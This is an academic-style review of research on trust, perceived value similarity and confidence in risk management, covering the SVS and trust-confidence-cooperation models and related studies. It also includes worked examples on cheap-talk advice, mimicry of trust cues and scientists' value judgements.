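If people rely on trust because they can't judge for themselves, trust should matter less to those who know the subject. Siegrist and Cvetkovich reported this pattern in 2000, from a study in which 90 American students rated 25 hazards. For hazards that people felt they knew little about, those with more trust in the authorities saw less risk and more benefit. For hazards they felt knowledgeable about, trust was not significantly related to perceived risk or benefit.

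Later results were less consistent. In the Forest Service surveys about endangered species, trust mattered more to people who thought they knew less, but the difference was smaller than among the students. On wildfires, trust predicted people's views of some practices, such as closures and mechanical clearing, whether they rated their own knowledge high or low. For other practices, the importance of trust varied with self-rated knowledge, but not always in the expected direction.

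Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues (2024), in *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge*, repeated the original study with 1,070 people, who each rated 33 hazards. They published their plan for the main analysis in advance. Higher trust again went with lower perceived risk, but the link was slightly stronger among people who felt knowledgeable (−.18) than among those who didn't (−.15), the reverse of the original finding. Knowledge made no significant difference to the link between trust and perceived benefits. The pattern was the same when they used only the original 25 hazards and the original method of analysis.

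Pauer and colleagues mainly asked people how much confidence they had in the authorities regulating each hazard, and they treat the answers as a measure of trust in competence. In the terms used here, that is closer to confidence than to trust. They therefore also asked whether the authorities were motivated to prevent harm, which is closer to what the SVS model is about, and the result was again reversed. The differences are too small to give much support to the opposite theory, that knowledge makes trust more important, but they make it hard to maintain that people stop depending on trust once they feel well informed.

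The original result may have been a fluke of a small sample, or people may have changed since 2000, now that anyone can look up a hazard online and feel knowledgeable about it. Three other studies, of student loans and environmental pollution, found that trust had more effect on support for policies when people felt less knowledgeable, but studies of behaviour during the COVID-19 pandemic gave mixed results.

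Another possibility is that control matters, rather than knowledge. A nuclear engineer who lives next to a power station may understand the reactor but have no control over it, so she depends on the people who run it. *Trust is good, control is better* reports three surveys, with a total of 1,938 people, about the coronavirus, climate change and the suffering of farmed animals. How threatened people felt depended on whether they thought the government meant well, and this link varied with how much personal control they felt they had. The result held after accounting for perceived knowledge. In the 2024 data, too, trust was more closely related to perceived risk among people who felt little control (−.13) than among those who felt more (−.10). The difference is again small, and Pauer and colleagues treat it as exploratory because they had described the analysis only vaguely beforehand.

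If perceived similarity matters because people lack control, it could matter even to an expert. The retired neurosurgeon will be unconscious during the operation and so unable to control how much tumour Dr Lund decides to leave.

### Sharing the values of a country

The studies described so far concern trust in particular agencies. Beilmann and Lilleoja (2015), in *Social Trust and Value Similarity*, used European Social Survey data on 51,308 people in 29 countries to ask whether people whose values are typical of their country trust others more in general. In Scandinavia, where trust is high, people with typical values were more trusting. In countries where trust is low, they tended to be less trusting than people with unusual values.

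This isn't a direct test of the SVS model, because Beilmann and Lilleoja measured how closely each person's values actually matched those prevailing in the country, rather than perceived similarity in salient values. A Dane may have typical values without knowing it. The reversal still shows that matching values don't automatically produce trust. Two people who both believe in looking after themselves first share a value that gives them good reason to be wary of each other. If such values are common in low-trust countries, a typical citizen there may expect others to be as self-interested as he is. Edwards and Cable likewise found that it matters which values employees and their employers share.

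The SVS model tacitly assumes that the shared value would lead the other party to act as the truster wants. This assumption is easy to overlook in most studies of risk managers, because a manager who shares a villager's concern for safety will usually protect the villager too.

### Which comes first

The Colorado survey also tested whether trust connects perceived similarity with approval, as the SVS model requires. The researchers compared two versions of the model. In one, perceived similarity could affect attitudes to prescribed burning and forest thinning only through trust. The other added a direct path from similarity to each attitude. The two extra paths hardly improved the fit (chi-square fell from 440.9 to 438.2, well within chance), so the simpler version was enough.

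But the same data would fit quite different stories. If similarity is related to approval only through trust, then, in a simple linear model,

correlation of similarity with approval = correlation of similarity with trust × correlation of trust with approval

This equation holds if similarity produces trust and trust produces approval. It holds equally well if approval produces trust and trust then produces a feeling of similarity, or if trust produces both of the others. One survey of these three variables can't distinguish between them, however many people answer it. (There was also a problem with what the Colorado researchers called trust. Some of their questions were about whether the Forest Service knows how to plan burns and fight fires, and another asked for a grade on its performance, so confidence may have done much of the connecting.)

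Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon made this objection in 2006, arguing that prior attitudes may produce both perceived similarity and trust. Someone who has always liked nuclear power will probably approve of a regulator that licenses it. If a researcher asks, she will say that the regulator thinks as she does and that she trusts it, even if neither view caused the other.

Their earlier work gives this some support. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2003), in *Exploring the Dimensionality of Trust in Risk Regulation*, asked people about government regulation of five risks and found that their views were surprisingly similar across the five. They also reduced a long list of questions about trust to two dimensions, one of which was a general trust covering many aspects. On the SVS model, different problems bring different values to mind, so trust in the government should vary more from one risk to the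 next. People may instead have a general opinion of the government and apply it to whatever risk the researcher mentions. The five risks may also have brought much the same values to mind.

Lennart Sjöberg doubted that trust matters very much. Sjöberg (2001), in *Limits of Knowledge and the Limited Importance of Trust*, put the correlation between trust and perceived risk at about .3, so trust explains roughly 9% of the variation in perceived risk. He argued that people think there are limits to what anyone knows. Someone may believe that the nuclear authorities are honest and share her goals, and still worry about effects that nobody has discovered yet. Both politicians and the public thought that technology had many unknown effects, and this belief explained their perceptions of risk better than trust did, but experts on nuclear waste seemed to think that little in their field remained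 unknown. In *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes* (2002), Sjöberg added that people also object to some technologies because they seem to tamper with nature. Other researchers have reported much stronger links, with trust explaining up to 70% of the variation in perceived risk in some studies, so the strength of the link seems to depend heavily on the hazard and the questions asked.

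Sjöberg's criticism applies to the last step of the model, from trust to perceived risk, but not to the earlier step, from perceived similarity to trust. The villager could trust the Forest Service entirely because it shares her concern for houses and still fear the fire, since the wind could change. Poortinga and Pidgeon's objection is more serious for the question of how much similarity affects trust, because it applies directly to the earlier step.

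Cvetkovich, defending the model, accepts that shared values sometimes affect approval directly as well as through trust, but doesn't think this refutes the model, which was never meant to rule it out. That seems right, but it doesn't answer the objection about prior attitudes. Evidence about timing is more useful. Pauer and colleagues note that Vivianne Visschers and Siegrist measured trust in experts and decision-makers five months before the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, and that this trust predicted how the public later responded to the risk. The later responses can't have caused the earlier trust, although a long-standing attitude to nuclear power could have influenced both.

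The strongest reply comes from experiments in which researchers set the level of similarity themselves, as Byrne did with his invented strangers. Prior attitudes then can't determine who receives a like-minded adviser. In one such experiment on advice about risk, the adviser's similarity in values and the quality of their past advice both affected how much trust people expressed, and neither effect depended on the other.

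## The trust, confidence and cooperation model, from 2003

Researchers who report that a community "trusts" an agency can mean either that people think officials care about the right things or that people think officials have done their job well so far. Some surveys mixed the two. The Colorado survey, for example, counted the Forest Service's skill at fighting fires as part of trust.

Earle (2009), in *Trust, Confidence, and the 2008 Global Financial Crisis*, observed that most discussions of the crisis used "trust" and "confidence" interchangeably and defined neither. Yet a loss of trust and a loss of confidence call for different remedies, as Sitkin and Roth had argued about rules at work. A government guarantee can restore the confidence of a saver who fears that her bank has made bad loans, but it won't make her trust directors who she thinks would sacrifice her savings for a bonus.

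*Test of a Trust and Confidence Model in the Applied Context* (Siegrist, Earle and Gutscher, 2003) proposed that trust and confidence are separate reasons for cooperating, although each can sometimes affect the other. This proposal became the trust, confidence and cooperation (TCC) model, which keeps the SVS model's account of trust and adds confidence as a second route to cooperation.

### Two routes to cooperation

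Suppose a phone company wants to put up a mast near a village school. A mother learns that the company once moved a mast away from a playground at its own expense, and that radiation from its masts has stayed below the legal limit for nine years. In the TCC model, moving the mast counts as morality information because it reflects what the company values. The nine years of readings are performance information, a record of behaviour that could also describe a machine such as a boiler.

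As in the SVS model, she trusts the company if it seems to share the values that the mast has brought to mind. Her confidence comes from the readings, and from any rules or inspections that limit what the company can do in future. Trust and confidence both make her more willing to cooperate, which here means accepting the mast. In other cases, cooperating could mean supporting a policy or buying a product.

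Trust also affects confidence. Earle and Siegrist (2008), in *On the Relation Between Trust and Fairness in Environmental Risk Management*, say that people judge another party's performance within a relationship defined by that party's values. If one reading exceeds the limit, a mother who trusts the company may blame a faulty meter, while one who distrusts it may wonder how many other high readings it has hidden.

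Research on how people form impressions supports this part of the model. *Unethical and Inept?* (Stellar and Willer, 2019) reports six studies in which 1,567 participants judged people who had, for example, cheated on a laboratory task. Participants used what they knew of someone's morality to judge that person's competence, even though people generally believe the two are unrelated.

Morality may also change how much competence adds to trust. For example, a skilled burglar is a worse person to hire as a locksmith than a clumsy one. Zheng et al. (2023), in *When does competence matter*, treat character as having this effect and suggest that assurances in the situation may substitute for good character.

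Earle and Siegrist go further and hold that when people distrust officials, even a fair process can't produce confidence or cooperation. This claim seems too strong, because airline passengers can rely on safety rules even if they despise the airline's owners.

In this model, trust doesn't have to involve affection. Daniel McAllister, who studied managers and professionals, described a kind of trust that grows from emotional bonds and repeated acts of care. The mother can decide that the phone company shares her values without ever meeting anyone who works there. Twyman and colleagues therefore warn against treating the two theories as versions of each other.

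### Two river authorities

In an invented example, a town has to choose between two river authorities, Eastern and Western. Most people there want the river left as wild as possible. Eastern's officials agree with them, but misjudged six of the last ten floods. Western's officials see the river mainly as a shipping route, but misjudged only one. Whichever authority the town joins will have to decide whether to drain a marsh where herons nest, which the townspeople regard as a moral question, and forecast how high the river will rise after heavy rain, which is a technical one.

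The model predicts that people will prefer Eastern to decide about the marsh and Western to make the forecast. A simple version of the reasoning is

willingness to cooperate = w × trust + (1 − w) × confidence

where w is larger for questions that people regard as moral. Suppose w is 0.8 for the marsh and 0.2 for the forecast. On a scale from 0 to 10, a typical resident gives Eastern 8 for trust and 3 for confidence, and gives Western 3 for trust and 8 for confidence.

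Those figures apply only if she knows both records. If she doesn't, she may judge each authority's competence by its values. Suppose her confidence in each authority is then halfway between the level its record justifies and her level of trust in it. Her confidence would be 5.5 in both.

| Question | What she knows of the records | Eastern | Western |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marsh | Both | 7.0 | 4.0 |
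| Marsh | Very little | 7.5 | 3.5 |
| Forecast | Both | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Forecast | Very little | 6.0 | 5.0 |

Without the records, she prefers Eastern even for the forecast, although its officials' love of wild rivers doesn't help them predict a flood.

The weights in this example are invented, because the model doesn't supply any. Without them, the model is hard to apply to the many questions that are both moral and technical. During a flood, for example, an authority may have to open a sluice that would save the town but drown a farmer's cattle. The model could explain a preference for either authority, since townspeople who preferred Eastern may have seen the question as moral and those who preferred Western may have seen it as technical. To test the model, researchers have to establish how people see a question before asking whom they would rely on.

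### Electromagnetic fields

Siegrist, Earle and Gutscher first tested the model on electromagnetic fields, the fields around power lines and phone masts. They surveyed a random sample of 1,313 Swiss citizens aged 18 to 74 and used structural equation modelling, which estimates all the proposed links between variables at once and tests whether they fit the survey data. Both trust and confidence predicted people's willingness to accept these fields in their neighbourhood.

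The model fitted the answers very well, but only after what Siegrist, Earle and Gutscher called minor modifications. Twyman and colleagues recount that past performance was only weakly linked to confidence, and that trust directly affected people's views of competence. Siegrist, Earle and Gutscher suggested that the respondents knew too little about electromagnetic fields to use anyone's record, so they used trust as a proxy. The last row of the table shows this case.

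They offered that explanation after seeing the results, so it needed a separate test. In 2006 Earle and Siegrist gave people similar questions about one familiar risk and one unfamiliar risk. For the familiar risk, past performance was more strongly linked to confidence, as the explanation implied. For the unfamiliar risk, confidence did depend on past performance but was only weakly linked to cooperation.

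In both surveys, the confidence route was weak when people didn't know the hazard well, but a different part of the route failed in each. The explanation about familiarity is plausible but only partly confirmed. Like the Colorado survey, neither survey can show whether trust or cooperation came first.

### Moral importance and knowledge

Earle, Siegrist and Gutscher reviewed the research on trust and risk in 2007, in the opening chapter of *Trust in Cooperative Risk Management*. They found the same general pattern across studies, in which people trust those who agree with them or resemble them, trust affects how large they think the risks and benefits are, and those judgments affect whether they cooperate. But the strength of these links varied a great deal.

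Earle and Siegrist (2008) report in *Trust, Confidence and Cooperation model* that the link between trust and perceived risk seemed to depend mainly on how morally important people thought the issue was and how much they thought they knew about it. The review supported neither Sjöberg's view that trust matters little to perceived risk nor the view that it matters a great deal.

The claim about knowledge looks doubtful because Pauer and colleagues failed to replicate the study of 25 hazards. Earle and Siegrist tested the importance of moral issues more directly. In autumn 2004, they mailed questionnaires to people in Washington State and German-speaking Switzerland and got 525 and 759 usable replies, respectively.

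Each questionnaire described decision-makers who had either tightened controls on a hazard or kept them to a minimum, and who had either invited the public to take part or left the matter to officials and experts. In Washington, half the questionnaires concerned the depletion of fish stocks and forests, which people in an earlier test had found personally important. The other half concerned medical X-rays and radiation therapy, which those people had not found personally important. All the Swiss questionnaires concerned genetically modified food, and Earle and Siegrist divided the respondents into two groups by how much they cared about it. The table gives average trust in the decision-makers on a five-point scale, combining the cases with and without public participation.

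| Issue | Tighter controls | Minimal controls |
|---|---|---|
| Fish stocks and forests | 3.18 | 2.61 |
| Medical radiation | 3.75 | 3.91 |
| Modified food, people who cared more | 3.34 | 2.73 |
| Modified food, people who cared less | 3.27 | 3.40 |

The choice of policy changed people's trust by about 0.6 points when they cared about the issue, but made little difference when they cared less. Fish stocks and X-rays differ in many ways besides importance, but the Swiss result doesn't have this problem because everyone read about the same food.

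The model treats fair procedures as a source of confidence, because they are rules that limit what officials can do. It therefore predicts that they will matter little on a moral issue. In Washington, inviting the public to participate made no difference to trust on fish stocks and forests, but this was a weak test because it hardly changed how fair people thought the process was. The Swiss evidence is better, because public participation raised fairness ratings by about a third of a point among those who cared more about genetically modified food, while their trust stayed almost the same (2.98 with participation and 3.05 without).

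However, a later Swiss study found nearly the opposite. Siegrist, Connor and Keller (2012), in *Trust, Confidence, Procedural Fairness, Outcome Fairness, Moral Conviction*, asked people about real trials of modified crops. Fair procedures influenced acceptance more among people with strong moral convictions. Someone who thinks such crops are wrong may care more about whether opponents got a hearing. The study measured acceptance of the trials, not trust in the people running them, so it doesn't strictly contradict the earlier result. But it does make it hard to maintain that procedures matter only on issues people don't care about.

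The 2004 experiments also leave it unclear why the policy affected trust. A fisherman who reads that officials have protected the fish may conclude that the officials share his values, or he may simply be pleased with the decision. Earle and Siegrist asked about value similarity in the questionnaire but left the answers out of their analysis.

### Accurate advisers and like-minded advisers

Twyman and colleagues ran what they describe as the first behavioural test of the two routes. They asked 152 students at University College London to estimate the annual risk of death from 32 activities, including fairground rides, mining and heroin use. For each activity, the students saw one figure from a government agency and another from a consumer organisation. After each of the first 16 estimates, they saw the true figure, so they could learn which adviser was better. They made the last 16 estimates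 without this feedback.

The better adviser's errors had a standard deviation of 5% of the true figure, and the worse adviser's 20%. Neither adviser tended to estimate too high or too low. The government agency was the better adviser for half the students, and the consumer organisation was for the other half.

To vary values, the experimenters first had each student agree or disagree with five statements, such as "money matters more than most things". Students then saw a photograph of a representative of each source, with a short text about that person's values. One representative had given the same answers as the student to all five statements, and the other had given the opposite answers. One was also of the student's sex and age group, while the other differed in both. The source with the like-minded representative was the accurate one for some students and the inaccurate one for others,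 so students could not judge accuracy from shared values.

The experimenters measured use of the advice by how close a student's estimate came to each adviser's figure:

use of the better adviser = distance from the worse adviser's figure ÷ sum of the distances from both figures

If the better adviser says 10 deaths per million, the worse one says 20 and the student says 13, the result is 7 ÷ 10, or 0.7. To measure expressed trust, the experimenters asked students to rate both advisers at the end, then divided the better adviser's rating by the sum of the two ratings. On both measures, 0.5 means the student favoured neither adviser.

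| More accurate adviser | Expressed trust | Use of the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Government agency | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Consumer organisation | 0.55 | 0.58 |

Accuracy therefore affected both students' ratings and how much they relied on an adviser when estimating a number. Shared values also affected both. Students favoured the better adviser more when that adviser agreed with them, by about half a standard deviation, judging from the reported statistics. An adviser of the same sex and age group had a somewhat smaller advantage. The effect of values didn't differ significantly between the two measures.

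This was a mistake in this case. When two independent sources are unbiased, the most accurate way to combine them is to weight each by one over the square of its typical error. Here the ratio is 16 to 1, so the better adviser should get about 94% of the weight. Students gave that adviser roughly 60%, and some of the weight they gave the other depended on opinions about money and sociability that had no bearing on the death rate from scuba diving.

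The five statements concerned life in general, so this was not a close test of the model's claim about salient values. The advisers' apparent goodness may also have influenced the results, as Ajzen suspected of Byrne's strangers. Most students presumably think that being sociable is good and that people should be more moral, so an adviser who denied both would have seemed unpleasant as well as different. Twyman and colleagues acknowledge that people may compare advisers with an ideal, such as honesty, as well as with themselves.

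Expressed trust correlated with perceived similarity at only .25 to .30. In two earlier questionnaire studies of a nuclear waste agency, Earle and Cvetkovich had found correlations of .66 and .68. Twyman and colleagues suggest that the wider range of hazards may explain the difference. Another possibility is that people's existing opinions of the nuclear agency influenced their answers about both trust and similarity, as Poortinga and Pidgeon would expect. The students had no existing opinions of the advisers in the photographs.

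Twyman and colleagues found no sign that people judge a like-minded adviser's errors less harshly, which the TCC model allows for. But their design could hardly have shown it. Each student saw either an accurate, like-minded adviser beside an inaccurate, different one, or an accurate, different adviser beside an inaccurate, like-minded one. Here are two invented sets of trust ratings, one in which students forgive like-minded advisers and one in which they don't:

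| Adviser | With forgiveness | Without forgiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate, like-minded | 7 | 7 |
| Inaccurate, like-minded | 6 | 5 |
| Accurate, different | 5 | 4 |
| Inaccurate, different | 2 | 2 |

With forgiveness, a like-minded adviser loses one point for inaccuracy and one with different values loses three. Without forgiveness, either adviser loses two. For students who see the first pair, the better adviser's share is 7 ÷ 9, or 0.78, with or without forgiveness. For those who see the second pair, it is 0.45 with forgiveness and 0.44 without. The experiment shows that accuracy and shared values each matter, but not whether shared values make people more tolerant of a poor record.

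It also suggests that a survey asking people whom they trust may understate how much they respond to a good record. Students' estimates favoured the better adviser more strongly than their ratings did. They may have used the advice partly by intuition, without knowing how much they relied on each source. Or the ratings may have been a cruder measure, since students gave only five for each source and did so from memory.

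### Whether trust and confidence can be told apart

In *Trust and Confidence* (2010), Siegrist, who helped create the model, commented on how hard it is to distinguish trust from confidence in research. Part of the difficulty is how researchers define the terms. *HIV risk perception, trust and PrEP adherence among participants*, a South African study of people taking a drug to prevent HIV, uses the TCC model but defines trust to include belief in another's competence, and confidence as belief in one's own abilities or those of one's team or organisation.

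Careful definitions don't solve the problem if people who think well of an agency's values nearly always think well of its record too. In *On the influence of trust in predicting rural land owner cooperation*, Hamm, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) found this among 645 landowners in Nebraska, where more than 95% of the land is privately owned and the Game and Parks Commission therefore depends on owners' goodwill. The survey asked how likely they were to let the Commission do conservation work on their land or open it to the public, with and without payment.

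Hamm and colleagues expected six separate attitudes to affect cooperation. One was a general tendency to trust other people. The other five concerned the Commission: whether it cared about the public, was competent, had a good record, followed fair procedures and shared the owner's values. They had started with over 100 questions and tested them on several groups to find ones that measured these attitudes separately.

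Even so, the five attitudes to the Commission correlated with one another at .87 to .98. Confidence, meaning the expectation that the Commission would do its job well, correlated at .92 with perceived value similarity. With a correlation that high, a survey would need about six and a half times as many respondents to measure the separate effect of either one as precisely as if the two were unrelated. That would mean over 4,000 landowners, and more to separate all five attitudes. Hamm and colleagues therefore had to combine the five into one overall evaluation. This evaluation predicted all four kinds of cooperation, though not strongly (coefficients of .21 to .24), while the general tendency to trust others predicted none.

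Trust and confidence seem to be closely related but distinct attitudes, since a model that treated all five attitudes as one fitted the answers significantly worse than a model that kept them separate. Hamm and colleagues think that most people, most of the time, have a general impression of an institution and answer specific questions from it. An owner who has heard only that the Commission cares about farming may be willing to rely on it, and may then assume that it is also competent. The TCC model already allows people to rely on trust in this way when they lack knowledge, and 44% of these owners had never had any contact with the Commission's staff.

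Ignorance does not seem to be the whole explanation, though, because owners who knew the Commission better did not consistently rely less on their general impression of it. When cooperation meant opening land to the public without payment, that impression predicted it more strongly among owners with more contact (.41) than among those with less (.15). Knowledge and contact made no significant difference in most of the other comparisons.

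Other surveys have separated the two attitudes more successfully. In the 2012 study of crop trials, questions about competence, values and honesty formed three separate groups, all of which predicted acceptance of the trials. People may find it easier to keep the two attitudes apart when an issue is controversial, because an opponent of modified crops can easily think the scientists are competent and still object to their aims.

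The landowners' answers show that the two attitudes usually go together, and the London experiment shows that they can have different causes. These findings are compatible, just as taller people tend to be heavier even though diet can change someone's weight without changing their height. To find out what each attitude contributes, researchers need to show people agents like Eastern and Western, whose values and records point in opposite directions. Siegrist (2021), in *Trust and Risk Perception*, notes that most studies in the field are still surveys, which offer limited information about causes.

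## Whether shared values justify trust in other people

The London students had no good reason to favour like-minded advisers when estimating death rates, but the patient may have had a good reason to favour Dr Lund, whose decision during the operation would depend on her values. Whether it makes sense to rely on similarity therefore depends on what someone needs help with and how likely the apparent similarity is to be real.

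### Advice from someone with different aims

Economists have worked out how much a difference in aims can damage advice. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an adviser who knows something a listener doesn't and sends her a message about it. The listener then takes an action that affects them both. Economists call such a message "cheap talk" if the adviser loses nothing by sending it and is free to lie.

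Suppose a roofer inspects a woman's roof to see how much of it needs replacing. Before he looks, any share of the roof, from none to all, is equally likely to need replacing. She wants to replace exactly what needs replacing. He wants to replace slightly more, because larger jobs pay better. Each is worse off in proportion to the square of the difference between the share replaced and the share they want, and both know all of this.

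If he wants to replace an extra 5% of the roof and she believes whatever figure he gives, he will say 45% when the right answer is 40%. If she expects this and subtracts 5 points, he will add 10, and so on, until exact figures are useless. But he can still usefully tell her whether the damage is slight, moderate or severe, because exaggerating by a whole category would usually make the job larger than he wants.

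When he names a category, she replaces the midpoint of the range it covers. He will name categories honestly only if, at the boundary between two of them, he likes their midpoints equally. What he wants at the boundary is the boundary plus b, where b is the difference between his aims and hers, so the boundary plus b must lie halfway between the two midpoints. Each category therefore has to be wider than the one below it by 4b. If the lowest category has width w, then N categories cover the whole roof when

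N × w + 2N(N − 1)b = 1

Since w must be more than zero, the most categories he can use is the largest N for which 2N(N − 1)b is below 1. If b is 0.05, he can use three. "Slight" then means up to 13% of the roof, "moderate" means 13% to 47%, and "severe" means anything more. If b is 0.1, he can use only two, divided at 30%. If b is 0.25, nothing he says can inform her. (She may also learn less than this. If she ignores everything he says, he has no reason to choose his words carefully.)

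She could let him decide how much to replace, as the patient did with Lund, instead of interpreting his report. The table compares her typical error under each arrangement, in percentage points of the roof, assuming he uses as many categories as he can.

| Difference in aims | Categories he can use | Typical error if she interprets his report | Typical error if he decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 3 | 13 | 5 |
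| 10 points | 2 | 18 | 10 |
| 25 points | 1 | 29 | 23 |
| 40 points | 1 | 29 | 34 |

When their aims are close, she does much better by letting him decide, because her justified suspicion makes his reports vague, and that vagueness does her more harm than his extra 5% would. An owner who mistakenly thought his aims were identical to hers would follow his figures exactly, and so would also end up with the errors in the last column. Overestimating similarity therefore does little harm when the real difference is small. When the difference is large, she would do better to ignore him and replace half the roof.

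In this model, b is the actual difference between their aims for this roof, and both of them know it. Discovering that they support the same football club doesn't reduce b. If the discovery leads her to underestimate b, she will be more willing to act on his reports, even though they will be no more honest.

### Imitating people who share the values

In practice, the owner has to infer what the roofer wants. *Trust as Type Detection* (Bacharach and Gambetta, 2001) treats this as the central problem of trust. People can't see trustworthiness directly, so they look for signs of it and then have to decide whether to trust those signs. An untrustworthy person also gains from being trusted, and so has a reason to imitate the signs people look for, which Bacharach and Gambetta call mimicry.

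Suppose a pensioner wants a financial adviser who, like her, would rather avoid losses than chase high returns. In her town, 60 of the 100 advisers share this priority, and 54 of those 60 tell new clients that they hate losing people's money. If 32 of the other 40 also say this, then 54 of the 86 advisers who say it share her priority. Hearing it should therefore raise her estimate of the chance that an adviser shares her priority only from 60% to 63%. If just 4 of the other 40 say it, the proportion is 54 of 58, and her estimate should rise to 93%.

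She hears the same words in both cases, but the number of imitators differs, and she can't observe that number in a single meeting. It also affects what she can infer when an adviser doesn't make the remark. Such an adviser has a 43% chance of sharing her priorities where most advisers make the remark regardless of their own, but only a 14% chance where few do.

A cue of shared values can become less reliable over time. Once advisers notice that a remark wins clients, more of those who don't mean it will say it. A cue lasts longer if imitating it costs more than it brings in. Suppose an adviser shows a client that he keeps his own savings in a cautious fund. A cautious adviser would do so anyway, but one who believes in riskier investments might expect to give up £6,000 a year. He won't do it to gain £4,000 in extra fees, but he will to gain £10,000. The same cue can therefore be weaker evidence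 of shared values when an adviser has more to gain from the client's trust.

*Strategic dynamics of social mimicry* (2013) presents a game-theoretic model in which the amount of mimicry and the efforts to detect it depend on each other.

 In a simplified version, a client can spend £50 worth of time checking an adviser's history. The check exposes 80% of impostors, and exposing one saves her £5,000. Checking is worthwhile only if the share of impostors among advisers who show the cue is above

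50 ÷ (0.8 × 5,000) = 1.25%

The share of impostors tends to settle at about 1.25%, because clients check when it is higher, which makes imitation no longer worthwhile, and stop checking when it is lower, which makes imitation worthwhile again. This level depends on what clients lose and save by checking, not on how much the impostors want to succeed. Mimicry can therefore be rare even when the stakes are very high, as in a genocide, where people may try to pass as members of another group to save their lives.

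This reassuring result holds only if people check when it is worthwhile. If Cvetkovich is right that people judge similarity within seconds and are satisfied when the judgment feels right, many won't check, and imitators will do well. *Fake News and Misinformation* describes websites that posed as small, independent news organisations around the 2016 American presidential election. Their names, addresses and page designs resembled those of real news sites, and they ran eye-catching headlines about politics. Readers could have exposed many of them by looking up the publisher, but only if they had thought to do so.

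### Believing people on one's own side

Stories from fake news sites often reached people through friends who shared their politics. Rini (2017) argues in *Fake News and Partisan Epistemology* that giving more credit to what fellow partisans say isn't always a fault.

Her argument starts from the fact that people's choice of party reflects their values. If a voter has thought about his values and believes they are right, he has to think that people who share them tend to judge moral questions better than people who reject them. Political reports are full of moral judgments. When a neighbour tells him that a minister "lied about the hospital cuts", the neighbour has decided that an omission counts as a lie and that these cuts matter more than others. If the neighbour shares the voter's values, the voter would probably have made much the same decisions. He can then reasonably give the neighbour's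 report more weight than the same report from an opponent.

The argument that shared values justify trust works best for the parts of a report that depend on values. It gives someone less reason to believe a member of their own party about whether a hospital closed, since people of any party can tell whether it did. Many false stories get this kind of fact wrong by reporting events that never happened. Some philosophers conclude only that people who believe and share such stories may have an excuse, not that they are right to believe them.

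Someone with the opposite values can reason the same way. Each side then becomes more confident after listening to its own members, although they can't both be right and neither has learned anything that would show which is wrong. Rini could reply that nobody can judge testimony without relying on some values, and that it would be odd to rely on values one rejects. That seems correct, but it justifies trusting fellow partisans somewhat more, not ignoring everybody else.

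*Should we trust in trust* makes a more general objection, that basing trust on shared values tends towards cronyism. Annette Baier holds that a wife will leave her child with her husband only if she thinks he shares her view of good parenting. Many people may think this way, but it doesn't follow that they should. People can also trust someone who will tell them when they are making a mistake, which may save them from a disastrous one. A husband who thinks the baby should see a doctor when his wife doesn't may be better to leave the baby with than one who always agrees with her.

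Shared values still matter despite the objection, because she presumably trusts his disagreement only if she thinks he wants the baby to be well. They need to share that aim, but if they also shared every opinion about how to achieve it, neither could correct the other.

### Scientists and the cost of error

Shared values can be relevant even to factual questions in science, such as whether a chemical causes illness, because scientists have to decide how much evidence is enough. Dressel (2022) discusses the argument from inductive risk, in which science is a series of decisions that could each be mistaken. According to this argument, when the mistakes would affect people outside science, deciding well requires judging how bad they would be.

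Suppose two scientists study a solvent in a village well and agree there is a 30% chance it makes people ill. One thinks missing a real danger would be nine times as bad as raising a false alarm, so she should warn the village if the chance of danger is above 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%. The other thinks the two mistakes are equally bad, perhaps because a false alarm would close the factory that employs half the village, so he should warn people only if the chance is above 50%. She warns the village and he doesn't, even though they agree about the evidence.

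Wilholt (2013), in *Epistemic Trust in Science*, explains that research methods involve a trade-off between making positive results more reliable, making negative results more reliable, and getting definite results more often. Improving one usually makes another worse. The right balance depends on the consequences of each possible outcome, so the aim of finding the truth doesn't settle it. Wilholt concludes that, in the best case, trusting someone as a source of information includes relying on them to have the right attitude towards those consequences.

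The two scientists could avoid some of the difficulty by reporting the 30% and letting the villagers decide. But they had to make other decisions to reach that figure, such as which earlier studies to include and how to extend results from rats to children, and any of these could be wrong. Conventions also help, because if every laboratory uses the same threshold for a significant result, readers can interpret a result without knowing what the scientist cares about. Wilholt doesn't think conventions are always enough, because people outside science may reasonably expect scientists to take particular care to avoid some kinds of mistake.

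Wilholt's argument gives a resident good reason to care how a scientist weighs a missed danger against a false alarm, but hardly any reason to care how the scientist votes. As in the SVS model, only a few salient values matter here.

The values behind a study may be hard to attribute to anyone, because most research is now collaborative. Wilholt argues in *Collaborative Research, Scientific Communities, and the Social Diffusion of Trustworthiness* that trust in scientific results is always directed partly at groups of researchers. A reader of a study with forty authors can't compare her values with all of theirs. She would do better to find out how their field handles errors and whether other groups would catch a mistake.

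Schroeder, in *Democratic Values*, considers and rejects two ways to justify public trust in science that depends on values. The first is for scientists to be open about the values they used, but this is of limited use to someone who can't work out how different values would have changed the result. The second is for a scientist's values to match those of the individual member of the public, but no health agency can match the values of everyone who drinks from the same well. If each resident relied on like-minded scientists, the village could end up with separate reports for people who fear illness and people who fear unemployment, and no agreed basis for deciding what to do.

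Schroeder proposes instead that scientists who have to appeal to values should use democratic ones, meaning those of the public or its representatives. The proposal is attractive when a single choice greatly affects the result. For example, economists who estimate the cost of climate change have to decide how much less future harm should count than harm today. Damage worth £1 million a century from now counts as about £370,000 if they discount it at 1% a year, but only about £7,600 at 5%. The rate depends partly on what people today owe future generations, and it is hard to see why economists' personal opinions should settle that.

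Critics object that democratic values may not be the resident's own. If most of her neighbours fear unemployment more than illness, a report based on their priorities may be legitimate but still a poor guide to whether her baby should drink the water. Another objection is that scientists, like civil servants, may be right to go against what the public or its representatives want if their role and the principles of public institutions require it.

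These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the resident has two decisions to make. When she votes on whether to close the well, she and her neighbours need a report they can all use, and Schroeder's proposal suits that purpose. Advice on what to give her baby only needs to reflect her own priorities, so she has good reason to prefer an adviser who weighs the risks as she does.

### Whether people trust like-minded scientists

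Philosophers' arguments about who deserves trust don't show whom people actually trust. Hicks and Lobato repeated an online experiment on how people respond when scientists disclose their values. Taken together, the original and new results gave them no evidence that disclosure reduces trust, or that people trust scientists more when they hold the same values. However, participants may have found scientists more trustworthy for disclosing that they valued public health. The scientist's conclusion about whether a chemical caused harm may also have affected trust. Greater trust in scientists who value public health would fit Ajzen's argument about admirable qualities.

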